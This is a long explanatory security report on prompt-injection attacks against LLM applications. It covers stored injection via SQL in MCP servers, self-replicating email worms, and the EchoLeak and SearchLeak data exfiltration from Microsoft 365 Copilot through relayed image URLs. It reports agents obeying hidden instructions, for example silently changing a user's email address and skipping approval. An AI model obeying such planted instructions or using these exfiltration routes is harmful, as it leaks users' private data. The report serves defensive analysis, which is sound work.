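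These figures probably overstate the problem. The benchmark counted "United States" as wrong where the answer was "American", and the team turned off the models' step-by-step reasoning where it could. The team's company also has a model in the ranking. Strict matching can add many false errors. In *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs* (2026), exact comparison produced 10 false alarms over details such as the period in "Inc.", and 13 real errors remained after the researchers ignored such differences.

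Enforcing the schema more strictly does little to make the values correct. When the benchmark's team had providers enforce it for three models on 115 meeting transcripts, the share of correct values changed by between −0.7 and +3.3 percentage points. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) found the same for tool calls, the structured requests a model uses to operate other software. Llama and Mistral models already wrote every call in a valid format, and adding a schema changed their accuracy by 0.0 points. They still sometimes called the wrong function or gave it the wrong arguments.

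These experiments all measured mistakes made when nobody was trying to deceive the model. They show that a schema does not check whether a value is true, and an attacker can exploit that gap. In the lamp record, a false price is still a number. The description can be any text, including instructions stored in the database for another model to read. A link to the attacker's server with a competitor's price in it is also a correctly formed web address.

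The schema can also influence what the model writes. A field's key comes before its value, so the model generates the value with the key already in its context. The study of key wording tested this effect by changing only the keys. *Your Prompt Is Not the Only Prompt* (2026) put conflicting instructions in the prompt and the schema's field descriptions, using ten model configurations from two vendors. Some models followed the schema over the prompt. This is harmless while the retailer writes its own schemas, but a schema from an outside tool is untrusted data and can contain instructions, just as a web page can.

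### Fields too narrow for an instruction

A schema can stop injected instructions if its fields leave no room for them. In *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation*, Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues (2025) used two models. One read the untrusted data but could not choose the system's actions. The other chose the actions, and structured output limited what it received from the first to numbers, yes-or-no values and choices from a fixed list. The researchers also kept lists short, because a long series of numbers could spell out a message.

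In the researchers' shopping agent, the first model turned each customer review into two whole numbers from 0 to 10, one for how strongly the review supported the product and one for how relevant the review was. The second model received the median scores and the number of reviews. The researchers hid instructions in reviews, emails and bug reports for three different agents, and none of the attacks succeeded against the protected versions.

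The method does not stop lies, which the researchers explicitly exclude from its scope. Enough fake reviews can still raise a bad product's median score, and a supplier can still state a false price. Checking whether values make sense can catch some of these lies. *Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection via Tool Result Parsing* (2026) suggests requiring an age to be between 0 and 120 and a city to be a real place. The retailer could likewise hold any price that differs from the last one by more than half until an employee reviews it.

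The description and the picture address are harder to restrict. A useful description needs free text, so the retailer would have to keep the description away from any model that can take actions. Instead of a picture address, the model could return a product number from a fixed list, and the retailer's code could then look up a picture that an employee had already approved.

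## Database records that carry an attack to later stages

Instructions in the lamp's description could remain in the retailer's database until another model reads them. Security researchers call this delayed form of indirect prompt injection *stored prompt injection*. The model that reads the record may have more permissions than the one that wrote it, and developers often assume that anything in their own database is safe. In 2025, the security company Trend Micro showed how an old kind of database flaw could make the attack easier.

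### A ticket that creates a second ticket

Anthropic published a small server that lets a model use SQLite, a database that keeps its data in a single file. The server uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to tools. According to Trend Micro's *Why a Classic MCP Server Vulnerability Can Undermine Your Entire AI Agent*, the server pasted outside text straight into a database command and ran the command. This is the mistake from the O'Brien example, and it allows SQL injection.

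Trend Micro's illustration is a customer support system:

1. An attacker fills in the public support form. The text ends the intended database entry early and adds a second ticket.
2. The database stores both tickets. The second contains instructions for an AI agent, and the attacker has set its status to "open". It therefore skips any safety check that applies to tickets still marked "pending".
3. A support engineer or a bot later has an agent work through the open tickets.
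4. The agent reads the second ticket, follows the instructions and emails a file of customer data to the attacker.

The attacker never had access to the customer file or the email tool, but the agent had access to both. Trend Micro gives no success rate for the last step, which depends on whether the model follows the attacker's instructions.

An attacker could also put the instructions in an ordinary ticket without using SQL, but the injection lets the attacker control the ticket's other fields too. The important one here is the status.

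### The maintainers' response and the copies

Anthropic archived the code on May 29, 2025, 13 days before Trend Micro reported the flaw. Anthropic replied that the server was an archived demonstration and therefore out of scope, and it planned no patch. Trend Micro acknowledges that Anthropic had clearly labeled the code as a reference implementation not intended for production, but it counts more than 5,000 forks (copies of the code on GitHub) and concludes that thousands of agents now contain the flaw. People also fork code to study it or suggest changes, though, and nobody seems to have counted the systems that run it.

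Downloads are somewhat better evidence of use. Datadog Security Labs' *MCP vulnerability case study* (2025) describes an SQL injection flaw in Anthropic's reference server for another database, Postgres. The server was supposed to be read-only, but the flaw let an attacker run any command. Anthropic stopped supporting the server in July 2025, but in August people and automated systems were still downloading the main package 21,000 times a week.

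Other developers have made the same mistake. Snyk's *SQL Injection Affecting sqlite-mcp package* (May 2026) listed a flaw in a different SQLite server with a similar name. StarTree, which makes a server for another database, responded to a report by adding an optional login. The login reduces the severity, but Akamai points out that the injection flaw is still in the code.

Even an official patch would not have reached every copy. Wang and colleagues examined 63,243 model services exposed to the internet and found that 45.6 percent had at least one publicly known, remotely exploitable flaw.

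### What parameterized queries fix

Trend Micro mainly recommends *parameterized queries*, in which the developer writes a command with placeholders and the program sends the values separately. The database works out the command's structure before it fills in the values, so nothing in a ticket's text can end the entry early or add another one. In human-written code, this fully fixes the SQL injection.

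Text stored in a database can still be unsafe for a model to read. If a support ticket contains malicious instructions, the database stores them unchanged, and a model that later reads the ticket may follow them.

Placeholders give much less protection when the model writes the whole command. In Trend Micro's corrected code, the agent supplies both the command and the values. If a hostile ticket causes the model to write a command that deletes every customer, that command is valid SQL, and the database will run it. The corrected code also rejects any command containing a semicolon, which normally separates one command from the next, but a single command can still delete a whole table or add several rows.

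In *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation*, Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian (2026) argue that the model usually carries an attack to an existing flaw rather than creating one. This describes the pasted ticket well but fits model-written SQL less well, because a database that carries out a valid deletion is working correctly, and the mistake was giving the model an account that could delete.

Developers can get the full benefit of placeholders by writing all the commands themselves. The retailer's model could choose "look up a price" from a short list and supply only a product number. But developers must then predict what data every future task will need, as *Please Don't Kill My Vibe* (2025) notes.

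### Experiments with model-written SQL

Pedro, Carreira and colleagues (2023) began research on this problem with *From Prompt Injections to SQL Injection Attacks*. They built a job site with a LangChain chatbot. The model turned a visitor's question into SQL, LangChain ran it, and the model wrote an answer from the results. The chatbot's database account could read and change everything, so the model was the only safeguard.

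The team tried seven attacks on GPT-3.5 and repeated each one 30 times. One version of the chatbot could make only one query per question, while the other, an agent, could make several.

| Attack | Success, one query | Success, agent | Defenses that stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete a table | 100% | 100% | Permissions |
| Change a record | 100% | 100% | Permissions |
| Read a whole table | 100% | 100% | Rewriting, preloading |
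| Delete a table despite a ban in the prompt | 100% | 100% | Permissions |
| Read another user's data despite a ban in the prompt | 100% | 100% | Rewriting, preloading |
| Hide job ads, using text stored in one ad | 100% | 60% | Second model |
| Change a user's email address, using text stored in an ad | Not possible | 100% | Permissions, second model |

The bans were easy to get around. To read another user's data, the attacker simply claimed to be that user.

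The last two attacks are stored prompt injections. The attacker posts a job ad containing the injected prompt, and the harm occurs when somebody else asks the chatbot about jobs. In the final attack, the agent read the ad, replaced the victim's email address with the attacker's, and answered the original question without mentioning the ad. The attacker could then use the new address to take over the account.

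Pedro and colleagues then tried six more models. Two were too unreliable to run the agent. Every attack except the final one worked on the other four, including GPT-4. The final attack gave mixed results. GPT-4 resisted it, while PaLM 2 and Llama 2 changed the address but then revealed the change or got stuck in a loop.

The team tested four defenses on a bookstore application with about two million reviews. *Permissions* gave the chatbot a read-only database account. *Rewriting* altered each query so that it could access only the current user's rows. *Preloading* put the user's own data in the prompt, so the chatbot did not need to query for it. A *second model* checked the query results for hidden instructions before the main model read them. Rewriting took about 2 milliseconds and the second model about 0.4 seconds.

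No single defense stopped all seven attacks, but the four together did. This is a weak test, since Pedro and colleagues designed the defenses with those attacks in mind. They call the second model a partial measure because an attacker can try to fool it too.

All of these models are now old, and nobody seems to have published tests of the seven attacks on current ones. The closest newer evidence concerns whether models respect access rules. *Benchmarking Text-to-SQL under Role-Based Access Control* (2026) gave models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, roles that could query only certain rows, such as those of one department. Commercial models broke the rules less often than open-weight ones, but they still made errors. An access rule in a prompt is therefore unreliable even without an attacker.

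### Text that copied itself between mailboxes

A stored instruction can also spread. Many email assistants use *retrieval-augmented generation* (RAG), in which a program searches a store of documents for those most similar to the task and adds them to the model's context. If the assistant saves every incoming email in this store, a stranger can add text to it by sending an email.

*Here Comes The AI Worm* (Cohen, Bitton and Nassi, 2024) describes Morris II, a worm that spreads through the emails an assistant stores. It is named after the Morris worm, which spread across the internet in 1988. The hostile email contained instructions for the model to include private data from the other emails in its context when writing a reply, and to copy the hostile text into it. The recipient's assistant then saved the reply in its own store, and the process could start again.

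Each new infection therefore required the search to retrieve the hostile email and the model to obey it. The infection rate is the product of the two probabilities. The first experiment used 50 emails from one researcher's account and gave these results for Gemini Pro:

| Emails in the context | Chance of retrieving the hostile email | Chance that the model copies it and leaks data | Emails received per new infection |
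|---|---|---|---|
| 5–15 | 5–10% | 100% | 10–20 |
| 20–30 | 20–60% | 40–80% | 2–5 |
| 35–50 | 65–100% | 0–30% | About 10 |

A larger context made retrieval likelier but copying less reliable, so the text spread fastest with a medium-sized context.

In a later version of the paper, Cohen and colleagues used 2,000 emails from 20 employees of Enron, the bankrupt energy company whose emails are public. With 20 emails in the context, Gemini 1.5 Flash passed on the text and some private data in about one in five replies. When the search could return 70 percent of the mailbox, it retrieved the hostile email 77 percent of the time if the email began with an encyclopedia paragraph about Enron, but 19.5 percent of the time if it began with general praise.

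The team also passed the text through chains of 20 mailboxes. It survived more than 90 percent of the time up to the eleventh mailbox, and between 40 and 80 percent by the twentieth. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the rate stayed near 100 percent. These figures overstate the spread, because the researchers put the hostile email in the context at every step instead of relying on the search to retrieve it. The leaked data was also unreliable. With ten emails in the context, about a quarter of the email addresses in the output were wrong, often because the model made them up from people's names. The data also went to the victim's correspondents, not to the attacker.

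In a third version, *Here Comes the AI Worm* (Cohen, 2025) reports that each infected assistant compromised 20 others within one to three days. That is plausible at one infection per five emails. Somebody who sends 50 emails a day to different people would infect 20 of them in two days if all the recipients used a vulnerable assistant.

The researchers attacked only assistants they had built themselves. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) observes that the work shows such a worm is feasible, not that one has spread through public email systems. Other researchers have since demonstrated self-copying attacks on different kinds of software. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026) describes one that spreads between coding assistants through code repositories. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) presents another that moves between agent frameworks through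 the files they store, and *AgentWorm* (2026) reports one in a production-scale agent ecosystem.

### A detector that looks for copied text

Cohen and colleagues also proposed a detector, the Virtual Donkey. It measures how much of the model's output overlaps with each email in the context, and warns the user if the overlap is high. In their test it flagged every hostile reply and 1.5 percent of harmless ones. The test was easy for the detector because the hostile emails contained instructions for the model to copy them word for word. The researchers did not test it against attackers trying to evade it.

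In *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation*, Xiao (2026) tried a later public version on current models. Each hostile email asked the agent to add seven to a number and pass the procedure on. The emails came in six forms, including paraphrases and an encoded version. Xiao checked whether the text still worked rather than whether its words were copied, and counted an attempt as a success if the next two agents both added seven to new numbers.

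With GPT-6 Luna, 19 of 72 attempts succeeded. None succeeded with GPT-6.1 Sol, but Xiao had turned off Luna's reasoning and left some of Sol's on, which may explain part of the difference. The detector missed 8 of the 19 successful attacks. It also flagged 70 of Luna's 192 legitimate replies, including every one that correctly quoted a message or reused a template as asked. Quoting and template tasks made up half of the legitimate set, and plain acknowledgments caused no false alarms, so the false-alarm rate would probably be lower in everyday email. With a stricter threshold, the detector raised only 15 false alarms but missed 18 of the 19 attacks. Overlap seems to be a poor basis for blocking replies, since a filter that relies on it can let through paraphrased instructions that still work and block harmless copying.

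Restricting what the assistant retrieves may be more effective. *Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control* (2025) argues that an assistant should use only material that everyone in the conversation is allowed to see. Under that rule, an attacker's email to Alice could not enter the context when her assistant writes to Carol, because Carol has no access to it. This would break the chain, but the assistant could no longer use most of what Alice knows from other emails. Cohen and colleagues suggest a milder restriction, which is to store only emails from known senders, or only those the user has answered, although an infected colleague would be a known sender.

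### Limiting what a query can do

Database permissions are more dependable than instructions to a model because the database enforces them whatever the model writes. The retailer could give each stage its own account. The stage that reads supplier pages could add prices but not change or delete them, and the stage that writes the Friday summary could only read. SQLite has no user accounts, so operators using it would have to open the database file in read-only mode for any stage that only reads.

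The database account's permissions should enforce read-only access. In the Postgres case, the MCP server was supposed to enforce it, so an attacker who got past the server could write to the database. If the account had lacked write permission, the database would still have rejected those writes. *AgentNLQ* (2026) describes a system that writes SQL and blocks nine kinds of command, such as delete and update. This is useful as a second layer, but the designers of a blocklist have to anticipate every harmful command.

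A read-only account does not keep data secret. Trend Micro's support agent only had to read the customer data, and the harm came through email. Row-level permissions would help more. If the agent could see only the records of the customer whose ticket it was handling, a hostile ticket could leak only the attacker's own data. Pedro and colleagues rewrote queries because they assumed permissions applied only to whole tables, but Postgres can also restrict access to individual rows. For this to work, the application must set the user's identity in a way that a query cannot change.

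AgentNLQ also limits how many rows a query returns. With a limit of 100, an attacker would need at least 100 queries to copy 10,000 customer records, which gives the operator more chances to notice. The limit doesn't stop an attacker from copying a single valuable record.

A pipeline can also let the model write the query but never read the results. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) describes a design in which ordinary code processes the results, so instructions in the database never reach a model. This works for a chart of salaries by department, but not for a summary of customer complaints, because a model has to read the complaints to summarize them.

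### Labeling stored text

If a model has to read stored text, the database can at least record where the text came from. *Please Don't Kill My Vibe* proposes barring unsanitized text from prompts, a rule the database could enforce on query results. The retailer could label each description with its source page and withhold outside text from any agent that can send email.

A label can fail if an attacker can set it, as with the support tickets, whose "open" status marked them as ready for the agent. Trusted code has to write the label, in a field that the account storing the text cannot change. The label also has to follow the text into summaries and other copies, so the design has to cover the whole pipeline.

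### Withdrawing a bad record

Suppose the retailer discovers on Monday that the lamp page was malicious. It can easily delete the lamp's record, but the nightly program may have used the recorded price to draft an order, and the Friday summary may repeat the description. To find these outputs, the retailer needs a log of which records each program read before it wrote something new.

Software can collect part of this log without relying on the model. In *Lineage-Aware Memory Governance* (2026), a parser examined every query an agent ran and recorded the tables and columns it used, so the agent did not have to report them and could not leave any out. The test covered only nine exchanges with a sample database and was designed to control access to sensitive columns. To withdraw a record, the retailer would also have to log individual rows, because a log showing only that the summary used the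 description column could point to any product in the database.

Nobody seems to have published a test of withdrawing all the records derived from a bad one. A cautious version would mark them as withdrawn, so that no program uses them but investigators can still read them, and then rebuild each one from clean data. If the Friday summary drew on 200 records, the retailer could not reliably remove the influence of one and would have to generate the whole summary again. It would also have to remove the text from any retrieval store, which keeps its own copy. No database command can recall orders and emails that have already left the company, so the log should also record who received them so that the retailer can warn them.

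## Stolen data sent out through links: Microsoft 365 Copilot, 2025 and 2026

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant built into Outlook, Teams, Word and Microsoft's other office programs. It answers questions by searching everything its user can open, including email, files, calendars and chats. Once the user receives an email from a stranger, Copilot meets all three conditions for data theft: it can read private data, it can read text written by an outsider, and its answers appear in a browser that can contact other servers.

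Security researchers found two ways to make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak private data. EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711), which Aim Security published in June 2025, began with an email. SearchLeak (CVE-2026-42824), which Varonis published in June 2026, began with a click on a genuine Microsoft link. In both attacks, Copilot wrote private data into the address of an image, and the victim's browser sent the data out when it loaded the image. Microsoft's content security policy (CSP) should have prevented this, but both attacks got past it by using Microsoft's own servers.

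### An email nobody had to open

Suppose the lamp supplier sends a long email to a buyer at the retailer, and the buyer never opens it. A week later the buyer asks Copilot how to request leave, and Copilot's search finds a passage about leave in the supplier's email. The passage enters the model's context, along with the instructions hidden in it. SecurityWeek's *‘EchoLeak’ AI Attack Enabled Theft of Sensitive Data via Microsoft 365 Copilot* explains that the victim only had to ask about a topic the email covered. Aim called the attack "zero-click" because the victim clicks on nothing harmful, though the victim does have to use Copilot.

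An attacker cannot know what an employee will ask Copilot, and a passage about one subject matches few questions. Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, describes how Aim made retrieval more likely by sending one long email with separate passages on many subjects that employees ask about. Ravia reports that Copilot retrieved the email for questions on various topics, but gives no figures for how often it did so or how often the model then followed the email's instructions.

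Copilot first ran incoming text through a classifier, a program trained to recognize prompt injection. Aim addressed its instructions to the email's human recipient and never mentioned an AI, so the text resembled an ordinary office request. Ravia considers such emails inherently hard to detect, partly because there are few good collections of real injections to train a classifier on. A stricter classifier would also block more genuine requests, such as a supplier asking the buyer to gather documents.

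Next, Copilot removed links to outside sites from the model's answer. The model writes its answers in Markdown, which uses punctuation to mark links, images and formatting. A link's address can appear beside its text or on a separate line. The remover detected only the first form, but the program that displayed the answer rendered both as links, so links in the second form got through. vLLM's allowlist failed for a similar reason.

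A link would have sent the data only if the buyer clicked on it. An image needs no click, because the browser automatically requests the image's address, including any private data in it, to display the image. The remover also missed images written in the second form.

The CSP was the last obstacle because it let Copilot's page load images only from listed sites, and Aim's server was not listed. The list Ravia published has 29 different entries, 11 of them wildcards that approve every server under a name such as sharepoint.com. Microsoft's customers create their own sites under sharepoint.com, so an attacker can too. Aim found a SharePoint function that would fetch an outside address on request, but it worked only if the victim had accepted an invitation to the attacker's site.

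The researchers then found a Teams service that required no invitation. Teams uses it to fetch and store outside images for link previews, according to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*. In the final version of the attack, the model wrote an image address that pointed to this service and contained a second address, on the attacker's server, with the private data attached. When the browser requested the image from the Teams service, which the CSP allowed, the service requested the second address and so sent the data to the attacker.

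Copilot normally cites the documents it used for an answer, but the email included an instruction not to cite it. The buyer would have seen what looked like a broken image, according to *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025). The stolen data could be anything in Copilot's context, such as another supplier's confidential quote or an earlier part of the conversation.

Ravia calls EchoLeak the first practical attack on a language-model application that criminals could use. Willison (2025) calls it an extended variant of an attack already seen in a dozen products. His description seems fairer, since sending data out through Markdown links and images was an old trick. EchoLeak was new in getting that trick past so many defenses in a major product, without the victim directing the assistant to a hostile document.

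### Five months to a complete repair

Goldman (2025) reports in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* that Aim's researchers spent about three months examining Copilot and found the flaw in January 2025. Microsoft tried to fix it in April but found more problems in May. Reddy and Gujral date the full fix to May, and Microsoft and Aim both disclosed the flaw on June 11. Adir Gruss, a cofounder of Aim, told Goldman that five months was very long for a flaw like this. He attributed the delay partly to the time it took to find the right teams at Microsoft and explain a new kind of problem to them.

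A Microsoft spokesperson thanked Aim for reporting the flaw "so it could be addressed before our customers were impacted." According to SC Media, Microsoft's advisory also said that nobody had exploited it. No public evidence contradicts this, but customers could hardly check it. The buyer's browser contacted only a Microsoft server, so the request would have looked like normal Teams traffic in the retailer's network records.

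Microsoft runs Copilot on its own servers, so it could fix the software for every customer at once, whereas each vLLM operator has to install an update. But customers had to wait for Microsoft to act, and most did not know that Copilot needed fixing.

### A search link that gave instructions

Copilot's search page for businesses accepts a search term in its web address, as many sites do so that people can share or bookmark a search. But Copilot treated the term as a prompt and acted on it as soon as the page opened. An attacker could therefore use the search term in a link to tell Copilot to find an email and put the email's title into an image's address. Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) calls this *parameter-to-prompt injection*, where a parameter is a named value in a web address.

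EchoLeak's instructions were in outside content that Copilot had retrieved, while SearchLeak's came through a link that put them where the user's question goes. A system that ignores instructions in emails and web pages but follows its user's would have followed the ones in the link. Phishing filters were also unlikely to help, because the link led to a real Microsoft site.

The second part of the attack depended on timing. Microsoft knew that a model's answer could contain HTML, the markup language of web pages, so Copilot wrapped the answer in a code block, which makes a browser display markup as text instead of acting on it. But Copilot added the wrapping only after the model had finished writing. Until then, it sent the answer to the page piece by piece, and the browser acted on any markup it received. The browser therefore requested the image as soon as the image's tag arrived, before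 the wrapping turned the tag into text. This is a *race condition*, an error in which the result depends on which of two events happens first.

The request still had to satisfy the CSP, which allowed every server under bing.com. Bing lets users search by image using a picture's address, and Bing's server downloads the picture to analyze it. The attack gave Bing an address on the attacker's server with the email's title in it. Bing requested that address, and the title appeared in the attacker's log.

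An email's subject line can be valuable because many services put one-time security codes in it. The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox* notes that these codes often stay valid for several minutes. Someone who already knew the buyer's password could use one to sign in. The attack could also reach the text of emails, meeting notes and any indexed file the buyer was allowed to open.

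Varonis considers all three parts necessary, so fixing any one of them would have stopped this attack. Without the link, the attacker could not have gotten markup into the answer. Without the timing error, the markup would have been harmless text, and without Bing, the browser would have blocked the request.

*M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), Microsoft's advisory of June 4, describes the flaw as fully mitigated and not exploited. It does not specify which part Microsoft repaired. If Microsoft changed only how Copilot handles links, an attacker who got instructions into Copilot by email could still use the other two errors.

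Microsoft rated both flaws critical, but their CVSS scores are far apart. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) gives EchoLeak 9.3, while Microsoft gave SearchLeak 6.5. The Hacker News' *One-Click Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Could Have Let Attackers Steal Emails* (2026) reported that the US National Vulnerability Database scored SearchLeak 7.5, though The Next Web found a score of 6.5 in the same database. Microsoft's 6.5 becomes 7.5 under the CVSS formula if the attack is rated as needing no action from the victim, so the gap between those two scores may depend only on whether the rater counted the victim's click.

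### Approved servers that would fetch anything

In each attack, the victim's browser sent a request to a Microsoft server, which then sent a request to the attacker. A CSP is an instruction to a browser, so it had no effect on the server's request.

| Check | Address it applied to | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Copilot's link remover (EchoLeak) | None, because it did not recognize the notation | The image stayed in the answer |
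| Phishing filters (SearchLeak) | Copilot's own search page | The link looked safe |
| CSP (EchoLeak) | The Teams preview service | Allowed |
| CSP (SearchLeak) | Bing's image search | Allowed |
| No check (both attacks) | The attacker's server | The Microsoft server delivered the data |

Both attacks put the attacker's address after the question mark in the web address that the browser requested. A CSP ignores that part and compares only the server's name and, if the list specifies one, the path to a page. The attacks worked because the Microsoft servers fetched the attacker's address themselves. If Teams or Bing had instead redirected the browser to the attacker's server, the browser would have checked the new address against the list and refused to load it.

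A firewall at the retailer would have had the same limitation as the CSP, because it would only have detected a connection to Microsoft. Egress control on the retailer's network cannot restrict requests that another company's servers make.

Both services allowed a form of server-side request forgery (SSRF). In the vLLM case, SSRF endangered internal systems, but here the attacker only needed the servers to request a public address. Link previews and image searches are meant to do this, which may be why nobody had treated them as dangerous.

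The list that Ravia published in 2025 already included Bing. If Microsoft had responded to EchoLeak only by changing the Teams service, the next attacker could still have used Bing.

An approved site can also leak data without relaying it anywhere. Willison, in *45 posts tagged “exfiltration-attacks”*, collects several examples:

- The email program Superhuman allowed images from docs.google.com. Google Forms uses the same domain and can save data that arrives in an image request, so an attacker could collect stolen emails in a form.
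- Salesforce's list for its Agentforce assistant still contained a domain whose registration had expired. Researchers registered it and received customers' data.
- Anthropic's Claude Cowork, an agent for office work, could contact Anthropic's own servers. An attacker could include the key to their own Anthropic account in the instructions and have the agent upload the victim's files to that account.

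In all three cases, the developers had approved a server's name without controlling who could receive data sent there. Companies that keep a list of approved servers would have to check whether each one fetches other addresses, whether strangers can store data on it, and who owns it now.

### Four related cases

Four other flaws in Copilot and in Rovo, the assistant of the software company Atlassian, show how far this pattern extends.

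Varonis' *Reprompt* (2026) describes an attack on Copilot Personal, the consumer version. The attack began with the same kind of link as SearchLeak, but Copilot sent the data out through its own tool for reading web pages. Copilot checked the address for private data before opening a page, but only on the first attempt. When the researchers told it to do everything twice, the second request went out with the data intact. The attacker's server could then reply with further instructions, so the original link did not reveal what the attacker wanted.

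Varonis' *CoSnitch* (2026) reports a second attack on Copilot Personal. A link filled in a prompt, and an undocumented setting in the link made the prompt run without the user pressing Enter. The researchers found the setting in a Copilot response about why automatic prompts were impossible. The data again left through the page-reading tool. Varonis reported the flaw in December 2025, and Microsoft fixed it on August 18, 2026.

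Copilot Cowork, an agent that carries out office tasks, asks for approval before it sends a message. PromptArmor, a security company, found in *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files* that Cowork skips this step when the recipient is the user. PromptArmor hid instructions in a skill, a file that tells an agent how to do a task. Cowork then sent the user a Teams message with images whose addresses contained download links for the user's files. When the user opened the message, Teams requested the images, which sent the links to the attacker. Anyone with such a link could download the file. The attack worked in all five trials, and also with Claude Opus 4.7, one of the strongest models at the time.

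Rovo had a tool that would open any address the model composed, including one with private data in it. PromptArmor's *Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls* found that the attack worked even at organizations that had switched off web search, because that setting removed the search tool but not the tool for opening pages. Atlassian had not fixed this when PromptArmor published its findings, more than two months after reporting them.

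| Case | Where the instructions came from | What requested the attacker's address | Relay through an approved server |
|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | Email | A Teams server | Yes |
| SearchLeak | Link | A Bing server | Yes |
| Reprompt | Link | Copilot's page-reading tool | No |
| CoSnitch | Link | Copilot's page-reading tool | No |
| Copilot Cowork | Uploaded skill | Teams or Outlook, when showing the message | No |
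| Atlassian Rovo | Uploaded file | Rovo's page-opening tool | No |

None of the four related cases used a relay, because none had an allowlist that the attacker had to get around. All six cases share a more general weakness, in that a program requested an address the model had written under an outsider's influence, and the vendor's control applied to a different step. Reprompt's check covered only the first attempt, Cowork's approval covered messages to other people, and Rovo's switch covered only searching.

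Links that contain instructions also seem to be common. Varonis' *RovoBlast* (2026) describes one that worked against Rovo. These cases are weak evidence of how many products are safe, since Varonis and PromptArmor both sell security services and publish the attacks that succeed.

### What the repairs cost

#### Limiting what Copilot reads

An organization can keep a stranger's email out of the model's context. Aim's statements conflict on whether customers could have done this. Ravia wrote that, as far as Aim knew, no administrator setting could have prevented EchoLeak, but Aim Security's *EchoLeak*, a page of questions and answers, mentions that organizations can configure Copilot to ignore external email. With that setting, Copilot could not use the quotes that the retailer's suppliers send by email. The setting also would not have stopped SearchLeak.

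Reddy and Gujral suggest a milder version, which searches internal documents by default and includes outside mail only when the user asks for it. The buyer's question about leave would then not have retrieved the supplier's email, though a question about lamp prices still would have.

The equivalent defense for SearchLeak is to let a link fill in the search box but not run the search. This adds little work for the user, who only has to press Enter, but many people will do so without reading a long search term.

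#### Cleaning the answer before the browser sees it

Varonis recommends cleaning an answer as it is displayed. A program can still show the answer piece by piece if it holds back any text that might begin an image or link until it has the whole tag. The user would notice a slight pause at most. Waiting for the complete answer is simpler to program, but the user would see an empty screen until the model finishes writing, which could take 20 seconds.

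Better timing would have stopped SearchLeak but not EchoLeak, where the remover failed to recognize the notation. A more reliable remover would read the Markdown with the same parser that the display uses, then check every address in the result. It could also keep only permitted elements from a short list, such as paragraphs, headings and tables. Users would then lose any formatting that the developers had not thought to permit.

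#### Removing remote images

If Copilot had never displayed images from other servers, neither attack could have sent data without another click. Blocking these images is the simplest fix and probably the best default for an assistant that reads private data. The buyer would no longer see a photo of the lamp in an answer unless the retailer kept a copy in approved storage for Copilot to display. Icons and charts that Copilot draws itself would still work.

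The removal of links and images has to apply to the model's output. Reddy and Gujral mention changes by Microsoft that strip certain links and images from incoming external content, but a hostile email with no image in it can still contain instructions for the model to write one.

Clickable links would remain, and the first version of EchoLeak required only that the user click one. Copilot could show the full address of an outside link and ask for confirmation before opening it. This adds a click each time, and people may not notice a confidential price in the middle of a long address.

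With Copilot Cowork, Teams and Outlook loaded the images, so removing images from Copilot's answers would not have helped. Those programs would have to block remote images in any message an agent had written. PromptArmor instead tells administrators how to block downloads from SharePoint, so that an agent cannot obtain download links. This restricts users much more, because they can no longer download, print or sync the affected files, or open them in the Word and Excel apps.

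For products that need outside images, Reddy and Gujral propose a *signed media proxy*, a server that fetches an image only if its address carries a valid, unexpired signature. The application signs the addresses of images it has approved. Because the model does not have the signing key, it cannot add data to an address without invalidating the signature. This protection fails if the application signs whatever addresses the model writes, because the proxy could then relay stolen data too.

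Reddy and Gujral credit this proxy, along with a strict CSP, with stopping the attack in their table of defenses. They did not reproduce EchoLeak or run any tests, so the table is theoretical. Whether a strict CSP would stop the attack also depends on which sources it allows, because Microsoft already had a CSP.

#### Closing the relays

Microsoft could make Teams' preview service fetch an address only if it appears in a real Teams message that the user can see. A similar check would be hard to add to Bing's image search, which is open to the public, but Microsoft could move that service to a separate domain that Copilot's CSP does not include. If this worked, users would lose almost nothing, although other programs that rely on the old addresses might stop showing pictures until their developers updated them.

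Finding all the relays is harder. The 11 wildcards on Copilot's list allow every server under each name, including servers that Microsoft adds later. Replacing them with the exact servers that hold Copilot's icons and pictures would shorten the search considerably, though a picture would occasionally be missing when a team moved its files and forgot to update the list. Salesforce did something similar after its leak, correcting its CSP and, according to Willison, adding a separate list of trusted addresses to stop its agent from producing links to other sites.

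#### Checking the final destination

In both Copilot flaws, only the relay could check the attacker's address before contacting it. But the request to Bing's server looked like a normal image search, and nothing in it showed that a model had written the address. The server would need requests from Copilot to be labeled before it could apply Copilot's allowlist to the second address. Image searches and previews that started in Copilot would then work only for sites on that list, and people using Bing directly would notice no change.

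The same check is easier for a tool that opens pages itself, as in Reprompt, CoSnitch and Rovo, because the vendor controls the program that makes the request. The check has to cover every attempt and every redirect. A list of approved sites would make such a tool far less useful, because it is meant to read pages nobody has listed in advance. OpenAI instead checks the exact address, which lets a tool visit unfamiliar sites while refusing an address that the model has composed from private data.

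## Experiments with agents given hostile links

The researchers who attacked Copilot showed that their methods worked but published few figures on how often a model complies with such an attack. Laboratory experiments provide some of these figures. They also let researchers compare defenses under the same conditions, which is hard for outsiders to do with Microsoft's own service.

### Instructions in a link preview

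Many assistants fetch a page as soon as its address appears in a conversation and put a preview of it into the model's context. The preview can include the page's description, which is metadata that browsers don't show on the page. *Silent Egress* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues, 2026) calls an attack through this channel *implicit prompt injection*. It is a form of indirect prompt injection in which the software brings in the hostile text automatically, often without the user seeing it.

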